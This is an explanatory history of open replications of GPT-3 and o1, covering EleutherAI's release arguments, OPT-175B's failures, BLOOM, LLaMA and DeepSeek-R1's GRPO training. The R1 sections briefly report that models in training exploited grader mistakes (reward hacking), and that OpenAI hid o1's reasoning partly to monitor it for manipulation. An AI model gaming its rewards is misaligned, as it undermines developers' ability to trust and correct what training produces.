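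Small changes in testing could also outweigh the differences between models. EleutherAI found that scoring a model on the text of the correct answer instead of its letter raised results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, about as much as increasing model size from 6.7 billion to 175 billion parameters.

### The case for releasing the weights

By June 2021 EleutherAI had published a post called *Why Release a Large Language Model?*, in which its reasons began with the needs of safety research. EleutherAI thought the first AI able to transform society might be little more than a larger language model, and wanted researchers to study language models while they were still fairly harmless. Interpretability research, which examines the computations inside a model, requires access to the weights. Small models are a poor substitute for large ones because some abilities, such as learning from examples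 in the prompt, become noticeable only at large sizes.

There is good evidence for this premise. Black and colleagues listed seven studies of the limits and ethics of language models that earlier public releases had made possible. However, EleutherAI offered partly trained versions of GPT-NeoX-20B to anyone who asked, and by the end of 2022 it had received no serious requests. Even if the premise is true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a developer could give the weights only to selected researchers. EleutherAI distrusted that arrangement because companies have an incentive to play down risks and discourage people from looking for them.

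EleutherAI also argued that models of this size were not catastrophic, because GPT-3 already existed and no malicious AGI had taken over. That is reasonable evidence that GPT-3 would not escape human control by itself, but weaker evidence about what people might do with the weights. OpenAI ran GPT-3 on its own computers and could cut off a customer, so nobody outside the company had been able to fine-tune a private copy for fraud or propaganda and use it unobserved.

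The post set a limit on this reasoning. If EleutherAI's members had a model of unprecedented size, "say one quadrillion parameters", they would not release it, because nobody could know what it might do. A model that size would be about 5,700 times as large as GPT-3. The limit is sensible, but it rises whenever a company trains a larger model and nothing terrible happens, because that size is then no longer unprecedented and an open copy is acceptable by the same argument. This argument therefore suits groups that follow a leading laboratory and gives the laboratory no reason to release its own models. It is safe only if the dangers of a proprietary model become known before someone publishes an equivalent.

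The post also contains the 99% claim that Leahy made to the Open Source Initiative about the GPT-3 paper, with the reason that "the only secret was that it was possible". The percentage is rhetorical, since nobody had measured the damage. GPT-J supports the idea behind it, because it nearly matched OpenAI's model of the same size without OpenAI's data. But after knowing for a year that a full-size GPT-3 was possible, the volunteers still didn't have one. The method was easy to learn, but the hardware was expensive, and publishing the weights spares everyone else the cost of training.

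EleutherAI replied that the most dangerous actors could pay to build their own models. It listed six other projects with very large models, including Microsoft's Turing-NLG, Google's Switch Transformer and Huawei's PanGu-α, and cited OpenAI's own estimate that its lead over imitators was about six months at best. EleutherAI expected the most dangerous 1% of actors to cause more than 99% of the harm, and assumed that they would be well funded. If so, secrecy would mostly keep the models from researchers and other harmless users.

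The list shows that large organisations could not be stopped, but it doesn't show that the worst actors are rich. That assumption was plausible for political propaganda, and Leahy told VentureBeat that a government could hire a troll farm more cheaply than it could run a model. The assumption would fail for any ability that lets a small, poor group do great harm, and the price of training would then be a real protection.

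The post does not answer the argument that had persuaded Leahy not to release his model in 2019, that a careless release encourages other developers to rush. Black and colleagues came closer to answering it in 2022. They wrote that their case for release depended on the circumstances, chiefly that the leading laboratories already had better models and would learn little from theirs. They urged anyone considering the release of a powerful model to think carefully about what to release, how and when.

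In *Import AI 253*, Clark (2021) did not accept every argument but was glad to have them in writing. He was more puzzled that Google was supplying computing power for these copies without explaining why.

### Why it stopped at 20 billion parameters

In early 2021, EleutherAI hoped to have a model similar to GPT-3 by August, and by July its code could handle 175 billion parameters. But a worldwide chip shortage delayed CoreWeave's machines, and Leahy said the group was waiting for GPUs to arrive and be installed. The cluster it eventually used was too small to train a model of that size. Training GPT-3 took about 5.5 times as much compute as training GPT-NeoX-20B, so at the same speed the cluster's 96 GPUs would have needed some 10,000 hours, or 14 months, even without failures. Cottier estimated that the compute for GPT-3 had cost OpenAI millions of dollars.

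The group was also short of people. Its members had jobs or degrees, and Phang and colleagues report that many lost interest, delivered late or never delivered. Even the training run for the 20-billion-parameter model crashed more than once because the volunteers forgot to move saved files off a full disk. Afterwards several leaders left for paid work, and others followed because less was going on. Stella Biderman, who had managed the project, concluded that EleutherAI was teaching people skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then asking them to work for free.

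Many members worried about speeding up the race to AGI, but that worry is a weak explanation, because it did not keep EleutherAI from announcing a full-size model, writing the code for it and seeking the hardware. Gao and colleagues conceded that the Pile might bring powerful AI sooner, but argued that stopping development was close to impossible and that researchers could make AI safe only by experimenting.

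The two explanations are compatible if they apply to different times. Hardware best explains why the model finished in January 2022 had 20 billion parameters. Reluctance may help to explain why nobody pushed for a larger one afterwards, though EleutherAI itself gave a simpler reason: by the end of 2022 other groups had released larger models, the biggest as large as GPT-3, and researchers no longer depended on EleutherAI for access.

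### What the founders did next

In March 2022 Leahy launched Conjecture, a company that works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He wanted paid staff who would do the dull work and whom, as EleutherAI's retrospective half-jokingly put it, he could forbid to share dangerous knowledge. Gao went to OpenAI to continue his own alignment research. Leahy remained involved with EleutherAI and joined its board when it became a non-profit institute in 2023, according to the group's *The View from 30,000 Feet*.

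His public position changed more than these moves suggest. In early 2021 he had told VentureBeat that models would keep growing as long as growth improved them, and that nothing could be done about it. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and he later campaigned for governments to halt the development of AGI. His new position is consistent with the limit in the 2021 post, since he had never favoured releasing a model whose powers nobody understood, but it contradicts the premise that well-funded developers cannot be stopped.

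Those who stayed continue to defend openness. Nora Belrose, who joined the interpretability work in 2022, strongly disagreed with alignment researchers who think open models are bad for the world because they hasten AGI or help the wrong people. The institute now has 15 full- and part-time staff. EleutherAI's list of current projects includes safeguards that keep working after a user fine-tunes an open-weight model.

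## OPT-175B, BLOOM and LLaMA: why the first full-size copies of GPT-3 fell short

EleutherAI stopped at 20 billion parameters because it lacked the hardware to go further. Meta had enough hardware, and in May 2022, 23 months after OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper, it announced OPT-175B. This was the first completed attempt to copy GPT-3 at its full size of 175 billion parameters. Two months later BigScience, an international group of researchers, released BLOOM, which is slightly larger. Both models took about as much compute as GPT-3 or more, but many people who tried them found them worse.

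### Meta's copy

In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) aimed to match GPT-3's size and performance. They took the architecture and most of the settings from OpenAI's paper and varied the batch size (the amount of text the model processes between adjustments) mainly to save computing time.

Meta's researchers could not copy GPT-3's training text because OpenAI had not released it. They combined part of EleutherAI's Pile with Reddit comments and with books, stories and news articles from the corpus of an earlier model, RoBERTa. From each Reddit thread they kept only the longest chain of replies, which cut that source by about two thirds. They left out several of the Pile's collections, some because these made training less stable in trials with a 1.3-billion-parameter model. They also removed near-identical documents, which were especially common in the Pile. About 180 billion tokens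 remained. They wanted to train on 300 billion, as OpenAI had, so the model would go through the corpus about 1.7 times.

Meta let anyone download the smaller versions, with up to 66 billion parameters. It released the largest, OPT-175B, only to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry who applied for access, under a licence that forbade commercial use, according to Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022). OPT-175B was therefore not strictly an open-weight model. However, Meta was unusually open about the training, publishing the code and a 114-page logbook in which the engineers on duty recorded what broke and what they did about it.

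### Two months of repairs

The project had five engineers, about 1,000 GPUs and three months, according to Teague (2022), in *Has It Trained Yet?*, a set of notes on a talk by Susan Zhang. The engineers calculated that training would take 33 days if nothing failed. Their figures bear this out. Meta put the total compute at 4.30 × 10²³ operations, and the 992 GPUs in use each performed 147 trillion operations per second:

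4.30 × 10²³ ÷ (992 × 147 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.9 million seconds, or 34 days.

(The rule C ≈ 6 × N × D gives only 3.15 × 10²³. The higher figure probably counts calculations the software repeated to save memory, as it did for GPT-NeoX-20B.) In fact, training lasted from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022. The reference page *OPT-175B* estimates from these dates that training was progressing only 52% to 59% of the time.

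The team had spent the first month on about ten false starts. Some were worthless because of a bug in the code that splits each layer's arithmetic among several GPUs. One version of the training text contained stray escape characters, and the model lowered its loss by learning to predict them. In November the team launched run 11 with settings that looked good, including a learning rate five times GPT-3's. The run became unstable within a few hundred steps. The engineers cut the learning rate, put a tighter limit on the size of each adjustment, and replaced one of the functions inside the network with a simpler one. By the middle of the month they still had no strong evidence that these settings would work, so they abandoned them and started run 12, keeping as close as they could to the settings that OpenAI and NVIDIA had published.

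Then the hardware began to fail. GPUs dropped out, jobs hung for no visible reason, and memory errors stopped the run. Zhang and colleagues counted at least 35 manual restarts and estimated more than 70 automatic ones. They replaced over 100 machines in two months, though the run used only 124 at a time, with eight GPUs in each. Each stop left machines idle, which cost $2,500 an hour according to a logbook warning quoted in the course notes *Infrastructure and platforms for training*.

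The loss caused just as much trouble. It would fall steadily for days, then shoot up, and often it did not come down again. The number format was probably part of the reason. The team stored the weights in float16, which uses 16 bits per number and cannot represent anything above 65,504. It also turns very small values into zero, and many of the values used to adjust a model are very small. To prevent this, the software multiplies the loss by a scale factor before calculating the adjustments, then divides them by the same factor. If a number overflows, the software lowers the factor and tries again. When OPT's loss diverged, this factor tended to crash towards zero, while the numbers in the model's last layer grew abnormally large.

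Another 16-bit format, bfloat16, keeps fewer significant digits so that it can cover a far wider range, up to about 3 × 10³⁸. Meta's GPUs supported it, and according to Teague, Zhang described not using it as an oversight.

The engineers usually recovered by going back to a copy of the model saved before the trouble, lowering the learning rate and resuming training. They did this repeatedly, and once raised the rate but later lowered it again. They also tried a simpler optimizer twice. The first attempt was void because one of the settings had not taken effect. In the second, the loss soon stopped improving, and they went back to the original optimizer. The model had processed its 300 billion tokens after about 143,000 steps.

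The engineers decided most of these changes by arguing among themselves. Nobody knows how much each one helped or harmed the finished model, because finding out would mean repeating the run without it, which Zhang and colleagues point out would have drastically raised the compute budget. The logbook is valuable because it shows what to do when a run goes wrong. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 contains the settings but little of this guidance, and a team trying to copy the model needed both.

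### BLOOM and the public supercomputer

Hugging Face, the company that runs the main website for sharing models, started BigScience, and more than a thousand researchers from many countries took part. French research agencies contributed about €3 million worth of computing on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris. BLOOM was trained there on 384 A100 GPUs for three and a half months.

BLOOM was not meant to be an exact copy of GPT-3. It has 176 billion parameters, and BigScience wanted it to serve speakers of many languages. Its corpus, called ROOTS, covers 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages, and only about 30% of it is English. BLOOM processed 366 billion tokens, so its compute was

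6 × (176 × 10⁹) × (366 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP,

nearly a quarter more than GPT-3's. But it saw only some 110 billion tokens of English, about a third of the total that GPT-3 saw in a corpus that was almost entirely English. This alone would be enough to hold it back on English tests.

The BigScience engineers had practised on a model of 104 billion parameters, whose training was often unstable. After a spike in the loss, training could take 2,000 steps to recover, and after many spikes it never did. Halving the learning rate helped, as did adding a normalisation step directly after the embedding, the first layer, which turns each token into a list of numbers. This step has its own weights, so the engineers could not add it to a model already in training. They had to decide before the final run whether to use it, and they included it in BLOOM.

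BLOOM was the first model of GPT-3's size whose weights anyone could download. Rethink Priorities estimated that generating 150 million English words would cost about $240 by running BLOOM on a rented machine for a day, compared with $4,000 through OpenAI's paid interface. It also judged that hundreds to thousands of people had the skill and resources to run such a model on their own.

### Compute, people and data

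In the same study, Cottier compared the cost of OPT-175B with the cost of GPT-3. The ranges in brackets are his 90% intervals.

| | GPT-3 (May 2020) | OPT-175B (May 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All compute, including trials and failures | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

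The core team of 11 includes people who evaluated the model, which may be why it is larger than the team of five engineers in Zhang's talk. His best guess is that the cost of the final training run fell by a factor of seven in two years, though the extremes of his intervals allow for anything from two to 22. Most of the saving came from better chips. OpenAI had used NVIDIA's V100, which can do at most 125 trillion operations per second, and reportedly got 21% of that, or about 26 trillion. Meta got 147 trillion from each A100, between five and six times as much, and the two chips cost about the same to rent.

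The logbook provides a rough check on the estimate for OPT. At $2,500 an hour, 33 days of uninterrupted training would cost just under $2 million, which is within Cottier's interval. Two months would cost about $3.5 million. The extra cost of roughly $1.5 million is due to the failures and probably belongs in his total of $6 million.

Cottier concluded from nine case studies that compute had been the main obstacle to building a model like GPT-3. Everyone who succeeded could spend between one and ten million dollars on it, and he was 85% confident that no university group, volunteer group or very small company had built one alone. Sponsors could remove this obstacle, as the French agencies did for BigScience.

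Expertise came second. Salaries were small next to the cost of compute, at about $1.7 million for an average project, but they do not measure how hard it was to find anyone who had trained a large model before. Cottier also found that skill and compute could partly replace each other. He estimated that with a total compute budget of $2 million, only the three to seven best laboratories could have copied GPT-3 by May 2022, because they would have had to get nearly everything right the first time. With $10 million, a team could have afforded more failures and would have needed only about four people, with a combined two years of full-time experience training models with at least a billion parameters. Meta's team used part of its budget this way, paying for ten false starts and an abandoned run.

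Cottier ranked data a distant third. He estimated that GPT-3's raw text cost $660,000, with an interval from $270,000 to $1.3 million. He also estimated that gathering and processing text delayed GPT-NeoX-20B by about four weeks, while the lack of published training code delayed it by two months. Published settings saved a replication team perhaps 8% of its compute.

The ranking does not apply to the richest laboratories. Seven months after OpenAI's paper, DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3, Gopher, though it published nothing about it for another year. DeepMind and Google already had the machines, the engineers and the text. Cottier thinks they lacked only the knowledge that such models were so useful and improved so predictably with size, which they got from GPT-3.

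Cottier was explaining why others took so long to build a model like GPT-3. His figure for data covers the raw text, so we can learn little from it about how well anyone selected and cleaned that text. A team could therefore have overcome all three obstacles and still trained a mediocre model.

### How close the copies came

Zhang and colleagues tested OPT-175B on 16 standard tasks without examples in the prompt. It roughly matched GPT-3 on ten and did worse on three. On the other three, the scores of both model families rose and fell unpredictably with size, probably because those tests have few questions. When the prompt included examples, OPT did worse than GPT-3. Some of these differences may come from how the models were tested. The team took GPT-3's scores from OpenAI's published results, and on one reading test it could not reproduce OpenAI's score even when it ran OpenAI's own model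 through the paid interface.

OPT-175B also handled instructions poorly. It tended to write a conversation that began with the instruction instead of carrying it out. It often repeated itself in a loop, and it produced toxic text more readily than GPT-3, which Zhang and colleagues attributed to the Reddit comments in its training data. But it was better than GPT-3 at recognising hate speech, perhaps for the same reason.

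OPT's accuracy was about 2% below GPT-3's on average across the 14 benchmarks that Cottier could compare. His definition of a replication allowed a difference of 2%, so OPT just qualified, though he admitted that the threshold was somewhat arbitrary. When his study appeared, a reader objected that people who had used OPT complained it was much worse than GPT-3, and some ranked it below GPT-NeoX-20B. Cottier replied that if he were starting again, he would probably not class OPT-175B as a successful replication.

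Jingfeng Yang went further in *Why did all of the public reproduction of GPT-3 fail?* (2023), counting a copy as a failure if it was at least as large as GPT-3 but did not reach the performance in OpenAI's paper. By this standard, both OPT-175B and BLOOM had failed. But part of his evidence was a comparison with later versions of GPT-3, trained further on program code and on following instructions, which OpenAI's customers were using by early 2023. Yang observed that even the versions of OPT and BLOOM trained to follow instructions were far behind these. That is a fair complaint from someone looking for a substitute, but it doesn't show whether OPT and BLOOM matched the model OpenAI described in 2020.

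HELM, a set of tests that Stanford researchers ran on many models under the same conditions, makes it possible to separate the two comparisons. The table gives rounded scores on HELM's version of the multiple-choice exam MMLU, which uses five of the original 57 subjects. The last column is the share of head-to-head comparisons each model won, averaged over HELM's main tests.

| Model | MMLU (% correct) | Comparisons won (%) |
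|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, original (175 billion) | 42 | 54 |
| OPT-175B | 32 | 61 |
| BLOOM | 30 | 45 |
| text-davinci-002 (OpenAI's improved version, 2022) | 57 | 91 |

"Failed" is too strong a word for OPT when it is compared with the original GPT-3. OPT won slightly more of its comparisons than the original GPT-3 did, but it scored ten points lower on the exam. Guessing would score 25, so that gap means OPT had learned much less of what the exam tests. BLOOM was behind on both measures. Neither copy was close to the product OpenAI was selling by then. Users who tried OPT after using that product would have been disappointed even if Meta had copied the 2020 original perfectly.

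### Yang's explanation

Yang blamed how the OPT and BLOOM teams had prepared their text and run their training. OpenAI had trained a classifier to discard poor web pages, which neither team did. Both OpenAI and Meta had removed duplicate documents, but Yang inferred from remarks about the Pile in Meta's paper that many duplicates had remained in Meta's data. This is plausible, since the paper recommends further removal to anyone who uses the Pile, though it doesn't say how many were left. Yang also mentioned newer research in which duplicates did less harm than people had thought.

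Yang also thought the mix of sources mattered. Most of GPT-3's text came from the general web, while ROOTS contained a large share of academic datasets. Zhang and colleagues similarly guessed that PaLM, a proprietary Google model with 540 billion parameters, did well mainly because its text was better and more varied. Yang compared how much text each team had with how much its model processed in training. The last column of this table, the second number divided by the first, was added to his figures.

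| Model | Tokens in the corpus | Tokens seen in training | Passes through the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 780 billion | 770 billion | 1.0 |
| GPT-3 | 500 billion | 300 billion | 0.6 |
| OPT-175B | 180 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| BLOOM | 341 billion | 366 billion | 1.1 |

OPT was trained on exactly as many tokens as GPT-3, so the length of training cannot explain any difference between them. But OPT's corpus was barely a third as large as GPT-3's, and much of the text in the later part of its training was repeated. GPT-3's training also repeated some sources, but OpenAI had chosen those for their quality. PaLM is a less useful comparison because it was trained with about eight times as much compute as GPT-3, and would probably have outperformed the copies even if its text had been no better than theirs.

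Yang suspected that the many changes made to OPT's training in mid-run had hurt the model. By contrast, when PaLM's loss spiked, Google's engineers went back about 100 steps, skipped 200 to 500 batches of text and continued with the same settings. Yang also suspected OPT's use of float16 and BLOOM's extra normalisation step. BigScience had added that step to stabilise trials in float16. It switched to bfloat16 for the final run but kept the step for stability, although its own researchers had found that it made a model worse at tasks when the prompt contained no examples.

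The number format is a weak explanation for the final scores. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100 chips, and Yang notes that float16 was the only 16-bit format available on them. GPT-3 thus had the same handicap as OPT, while BLOOM, which used the better format, did worse than either. Float16 probably gave Meta's engineers a lot of trouble, but there is no good evidence that it made the model much less accurate. The normalisation step is a better candidate because researchers had tested its effect directly. Nobody retrained OPT or BLOOM with just one of these faults corrected, so the other explanations on Yang's list are still informed guesses.

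At a Stanford seminar in 2023, someone asked Zhang what she would change if she could start OPT-175B again. She wanted much more data and thought the training settings mattered little by comparison.

### LLaMA and Llama 3.1

Meta's next family of models, LLaMA, came close to fulfilling this wish. The company announced it in February 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. It trained the smaller two on a trillion tokens each and the larger two on 1.4 trillion each, all from publicly available sources. About two thirds of the data came from Common Crawl. The team removed repeated lines from this text and discarded pages that did not resemble those Wikipedia cites as references. Yang had regretted the lack of these two measures, among others, in the earlier copies.

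LLaMA-13B, with 13 billion parameters, outperformed GPT-3 on most of the benchmarks Meta reported, although it was less than a thirteenth of the size. In the HELM evaluation, it scored about 42% on MMLU, roughly the same as the original GPT-3, and LLaMA-65B scored about 58%, roughly the same as OpenAI's improved version. Meta again gave the weights only to researchers who applied, but someone posted them publicly within a couple of weeks. Other groups, including the Stanford team behind Alpaca, immediately built on them.

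| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute, relative to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 1 |
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 366 billion | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| LLaMA-13B | 13 billion | 1 trillion | 77 | 0.25 |
| LLaMA-65B | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 22 | 1.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 120 |

LLaMA-13B matched GPT-3 with a quarter of the compute. OPT used four times as much compute as LLaMA-13B and did worse on the exam, so a lack of compute cannot explain OPT's poor performance.

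Longer training would account for almost all of the difference, even without cleaner text. At the end of 2022, before LLaMA existed, Cottier used the Chinchilla results to calculate the least compute needed to equal GPT-3. He arrived at a model of about 15 billion parameters trained on roughly a trillion tokens, using a third of GPT-3's compute. LLaMA-13B is very close to that model. His calculation assumed no improvement in the text, so better text may have contributed only the small remainder.

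OPT and GPT-3 were the same size and were trained on the same number of tokens, so the Chinchilla results cannot explain why OPT fell behind. The two models differed in their training text and in how their runs were handled. OPT did worse on an exam of knowledge but had normal results elsewhere, which fits training on a narrower selection of text, much of it Reddit conversation, better than it fits general damage from a troubled run. The evidence therefore favours, but does not prove, the part of Yang's account that concerns data. Cottier's account still holds for the question he asked, because money for compute determined who could attempt a copy and when, but the choice and amount of text had more to do with how good the copy was. LLaMA also weakens Yang's claim that OpenAI's secrecy about its data made GPT-3 hard for outsiders to reproduce. Within the month, Meta equalled GPT-3 by training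 a smaller model on more public text, without knowing what OpenAI had done.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released for download in July 2024, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, about 120 times as much as GPT-3. Meta reported that it scored 87.3% on MMLU, against 85.1% for a version of GPT-4 and 89.1% for GPT-4o, then OpenAI's newest model. All three models have long been superseded. GPT-4 had first appeared 16 months before Llama 3.1 405B, so an open model matched it sooner than one had matched GPT-3. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size, data or training method, so Meta could match only its performance.

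Training still failed often, but Meta had become much better at handling it. During 54 days on about 16,000 GPUs, 419 unexpected failures interrupted the run, or one about every three hours. The daily failure rate per GPU was roughly a quarter of the rate in the OPT run. Software handled nearly all of the interruptions, and engineers had to step in only a few times. Meta had by then built into its tools the expertise that five people had improvised in 2021. Neither a volunteer group nor a national research grant could have supplied the compute. The 992 GPUs used in 2021, each running at OPT's speed of 147 trillion operations per second, would have needed more than eight years to do the same training.

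## DeepSeek-R1: matching OpenAI's o1, and others' attempts to rebuild R1

OpenAI published a description of GPT-3 that everyone who tried to copy it could read, but when it announced o1 in September 2024, it published the model's benchmark scores and almost nothing about its training. On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose founder Liang Wenfeng has said that its goal is AGI, released R1, a model with similar scores. DeepSeek published R1's weights and method but not its training data or code, so other groups tried to rebuild it.

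### What OpenAI disclosed

Before answering, o1 writes a long chain of thought in which it breaks the problem into steps, looks for mistakes and changes its approach when stuck. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the company trained it to do this with large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the developer adjusts its weights to make rewarded outputs more likely. Accuracy rose steadily with the amount of compute used for this training, and also with the amount used for each answer.

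On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for the strongest American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems on the first attempt, while OpenAI's previous model, GPT-4o, solved 9%. In simulated programming contests, o1 ranked in the 89th percentile of human competitors, up from GPT-4o's 11th.

OpenAI did not disclose o1's size, the problems it was trained on, its training algorithm or how the rewards were calculated. It also hid the chain of thought and showed users a summary instead. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) explains that researchers who tested an early version, o1-preview, received only the final answer and a count of the hidden tokens. OpenAI has since retired o1-preview from its paid interface, so outsiders can no longer study it.

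OpenAI said it hid o1's reasoning partly for safety. It hoped to monitor the chain of thought for signs of manipulation, which works only if the model can write freely, and it did not want to show users text that it had not trained to follow its policies. It also cited competitive advantage. People rarely write down how they think, as *o1-Coder* (2024) points out, so text of this kind was scarce and o1's hidden reasoning would have been ideal training material for a rival.

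### Guesses at the method

Outsiders immediately began guessing how o1 worked. In the month of the announcement, *Evaluation of OpenAI o1* (2024) suggested that it might generate several lines of reasoning in parallel and choose the most promising. In October, *A Systematic Assessment of OpenAI o1-Preview for Higher Order Thinking in Education* (2024) guessed that OpenAI rewarded every step of the reasoning, and *OpenR* (2024) presented software for training models this way. In December, *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) set out a roadmap for reproducing o1 by using search to generate good solutions for the model to learn from. By then *o1-Coder* could list 15 notable projects of this kind, including a preview of DeepSeek's model.

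The guesses were reasonable, although o1's scores suggest that search was not essential. Search combined with learning had produced AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, and OpenAI reported that o1's AIME score rose to 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts at each problem. But o1 had scored 74% with one attempt at each problem and no ranking.

DeepSeek tried both ideas and gave up on them, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its paper on the model. Rewarding each step requires a second model to grade the steps. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step in general reasoning, and harder to judge whether one was correct. The model in training also learned to exploit the grader's mistakes, which is called reward hacking. Search failed because a language model can continue a text in far more ways than a chess player can move. DeepSeek had to cap the search, and the model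 then got stuck on mediocre solutions.

These approaches failed during R1's development, but DeepSeek cautions that others might still make them work. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether o1 used them.

### The base model and R1-Zero

DeepSeek began with V3-Base, which it had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2024. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Its training compute was therefore about

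6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

ten times as much as GPT-3's but less than a tenth of Llama 3.1 405B's.

Developers normally fine-tune a base model on worked examples written by people before they apply reinforcement learning. DeepSeek suspected that such examples would limit the model to human ways of reasoning, so it trained R1-Zero without this step. It used a short prompt to instruct the model to write its reasoning and then its answer in marked sections. Software checked the answer by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or running a program against test cases. DeepSeek rewarded correct answers and correct formatting but did not grade the reasoning. It left out mathematical proofs because it could not check them reliably this way.

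### The group-relative objective

The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), came from an earlier DeepSeek paper on mathematics. For each question the model writes a group of G answers, and answer i earns the reward rᵢ. The algorithm compares that reward with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Aᵢ is called the advantage. Suppose the question is 17 × 24 and the model writes four correctly formatted answers. The mean reward for correctness is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

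| Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 408 (correct) | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| 398 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 418 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 308 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The training makes the first answer, including all the reasoning that led to it, more probable and the other three less probable. If all four answers were right, or all four wrong, every reward would equal the mean and the model would learn nothing from the question. The formatting reward has no effect here because it is the same for all four answers.

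The full objective limits how far the model may move in one update. Let ρᵢ be the probability of answer i under the adjusted model, divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. Training maximises

J = (1/G) × Σᵢ [ min( ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Aᵢ ) − β × D ]

averaged over many questions. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of the range. With ε = 0.2, making the correct answer 1.2 times as probable gives 1.2 × 1.73 = 2.08. Making it 1.5 times as probable also gives 2.08, so there is no gain in going further. (DeepSeek used a much looser limit, ε = 10, in R1's first round of reinforcement learning.) D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and the small number β, 0.001 in R1-Zero's training, sets the penalty for drifting.

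The usual algorithm, PPO, has a second network that predicts the reward from an unfinished answer. This network is usually about as large as the model, and predicting the reward is difficult when the model may later reverse its conclusions. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. PPO can work nearly as well, but in DeepSeek's test on a smaller model it did much worse with most public software's default setting. A team that tried PPO with that default could easily have concluded that the whole approach was wrong. In March 2026, *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) called GRPO the de facto standard for training with checkable answers.

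R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step, or about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. Its AIME accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. (The paper's first version, from January 2025, gave 71.0%, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026).) Its answers grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. One solution, in which the model interrupted itself to announce an "aha moment", delighted DeepSeek's researchers. The word "wait" became common only after about step 8,000, perhaps partly because DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer at step 8,200.

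### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek trained V3-Base again in four stages and called the intermediate models Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3. Arena-Hard, in the last column, uses a language model to judge replies to open-ended requests.

| Model | Training | AIME 2024 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on V3-Base | 77.9 | 53.6 |
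| Dev1 | V3-Base fine-tuned on a few thousand readable solutions | 59.0 | 77.0 |
| Dev2 | Dev1 plus reinforcement learning with checked answers | 74.0 | 73.2 |
| Dev3 | V3-Base fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 75.6 |
| R1 | Dev3 plus reinforcement learning on mixed tasks | 79.8 | 92.3 |

DeepSeek made the readable solutions from R1-Zero's output. It kept the correct ones, and human annotators and V3 rewrote them in a conversational, first-person style. DeepSeek warns that this style may make users trust the model too much, and that it reflects the company's choices rather than human-like intelligence. In the second stage, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance.

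About 600,000 of the examples for Dev3 were correct solutions sampled from the model after the second stage. The rest covered writing, factual questions and other tasks. In the last stage, models trained on preferences scored helpfulness and safety, since software cannot check these. DeepSeek used the preference rewards only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps because training on them for longer led to reward hacking.

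These stages mainly made the model pleasant to use. R1-Zero already scored nearly as well as R1 on the AIME, and it beat R1 on a Chinese mathematics olympiad, 88.1% to 78.8%.

### Scores against o1

DeepSeek compared R1 with the December 2024 version of o1. It took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because the model was hard to access from mainland China.

| Test | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (%) | 79.2 | 79.8 |
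| MATH-500 (competition mathematics, %) | 96.4 | 97.3 |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 2061 | 2029 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software, %) | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code, %) | 61.7 | 53.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science, %) | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| SimpleQA (factual recall, %) | 47.0 | 30.1 |

R1 matched o1 in mathematics and contest programming, where software can check the answers, but was much weaker on factual knowledge. On the 2025 AIME, whose problems appeared after R1's training, R1 solved 75% and o1 80%. Leaked test questions therefore do not explain R1's result, although R1 had led o1 on the 2024 exam. It is harder to say whether R1 also replicated o1's method, because OpenAI has not published it. The best evidence is in Hugging Face's progress note *Open-R1*, which reports a remark by OpenAI's Mark Chen that DeepSeek had found ideas similar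 to those behind o1.

### What it cost

Many people heard that DeepSeek had built R1 for under $6 million. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) gives the usual figure of about $5.6 million as the cost of V3, not R1. That figure covers the computing for the final training run, at a rental price of $2 per processor-hour. It is plausible. At that price, $5.6 million pays for 2.8 million processor-hours, and to finish the run in that time each processor would have to perform about 330 trillion operations per second, roughly a third of what such a chip can do in 16-bit arithmetic. Hugging Face collected several outside estimates that were also roughly in line with the figure.

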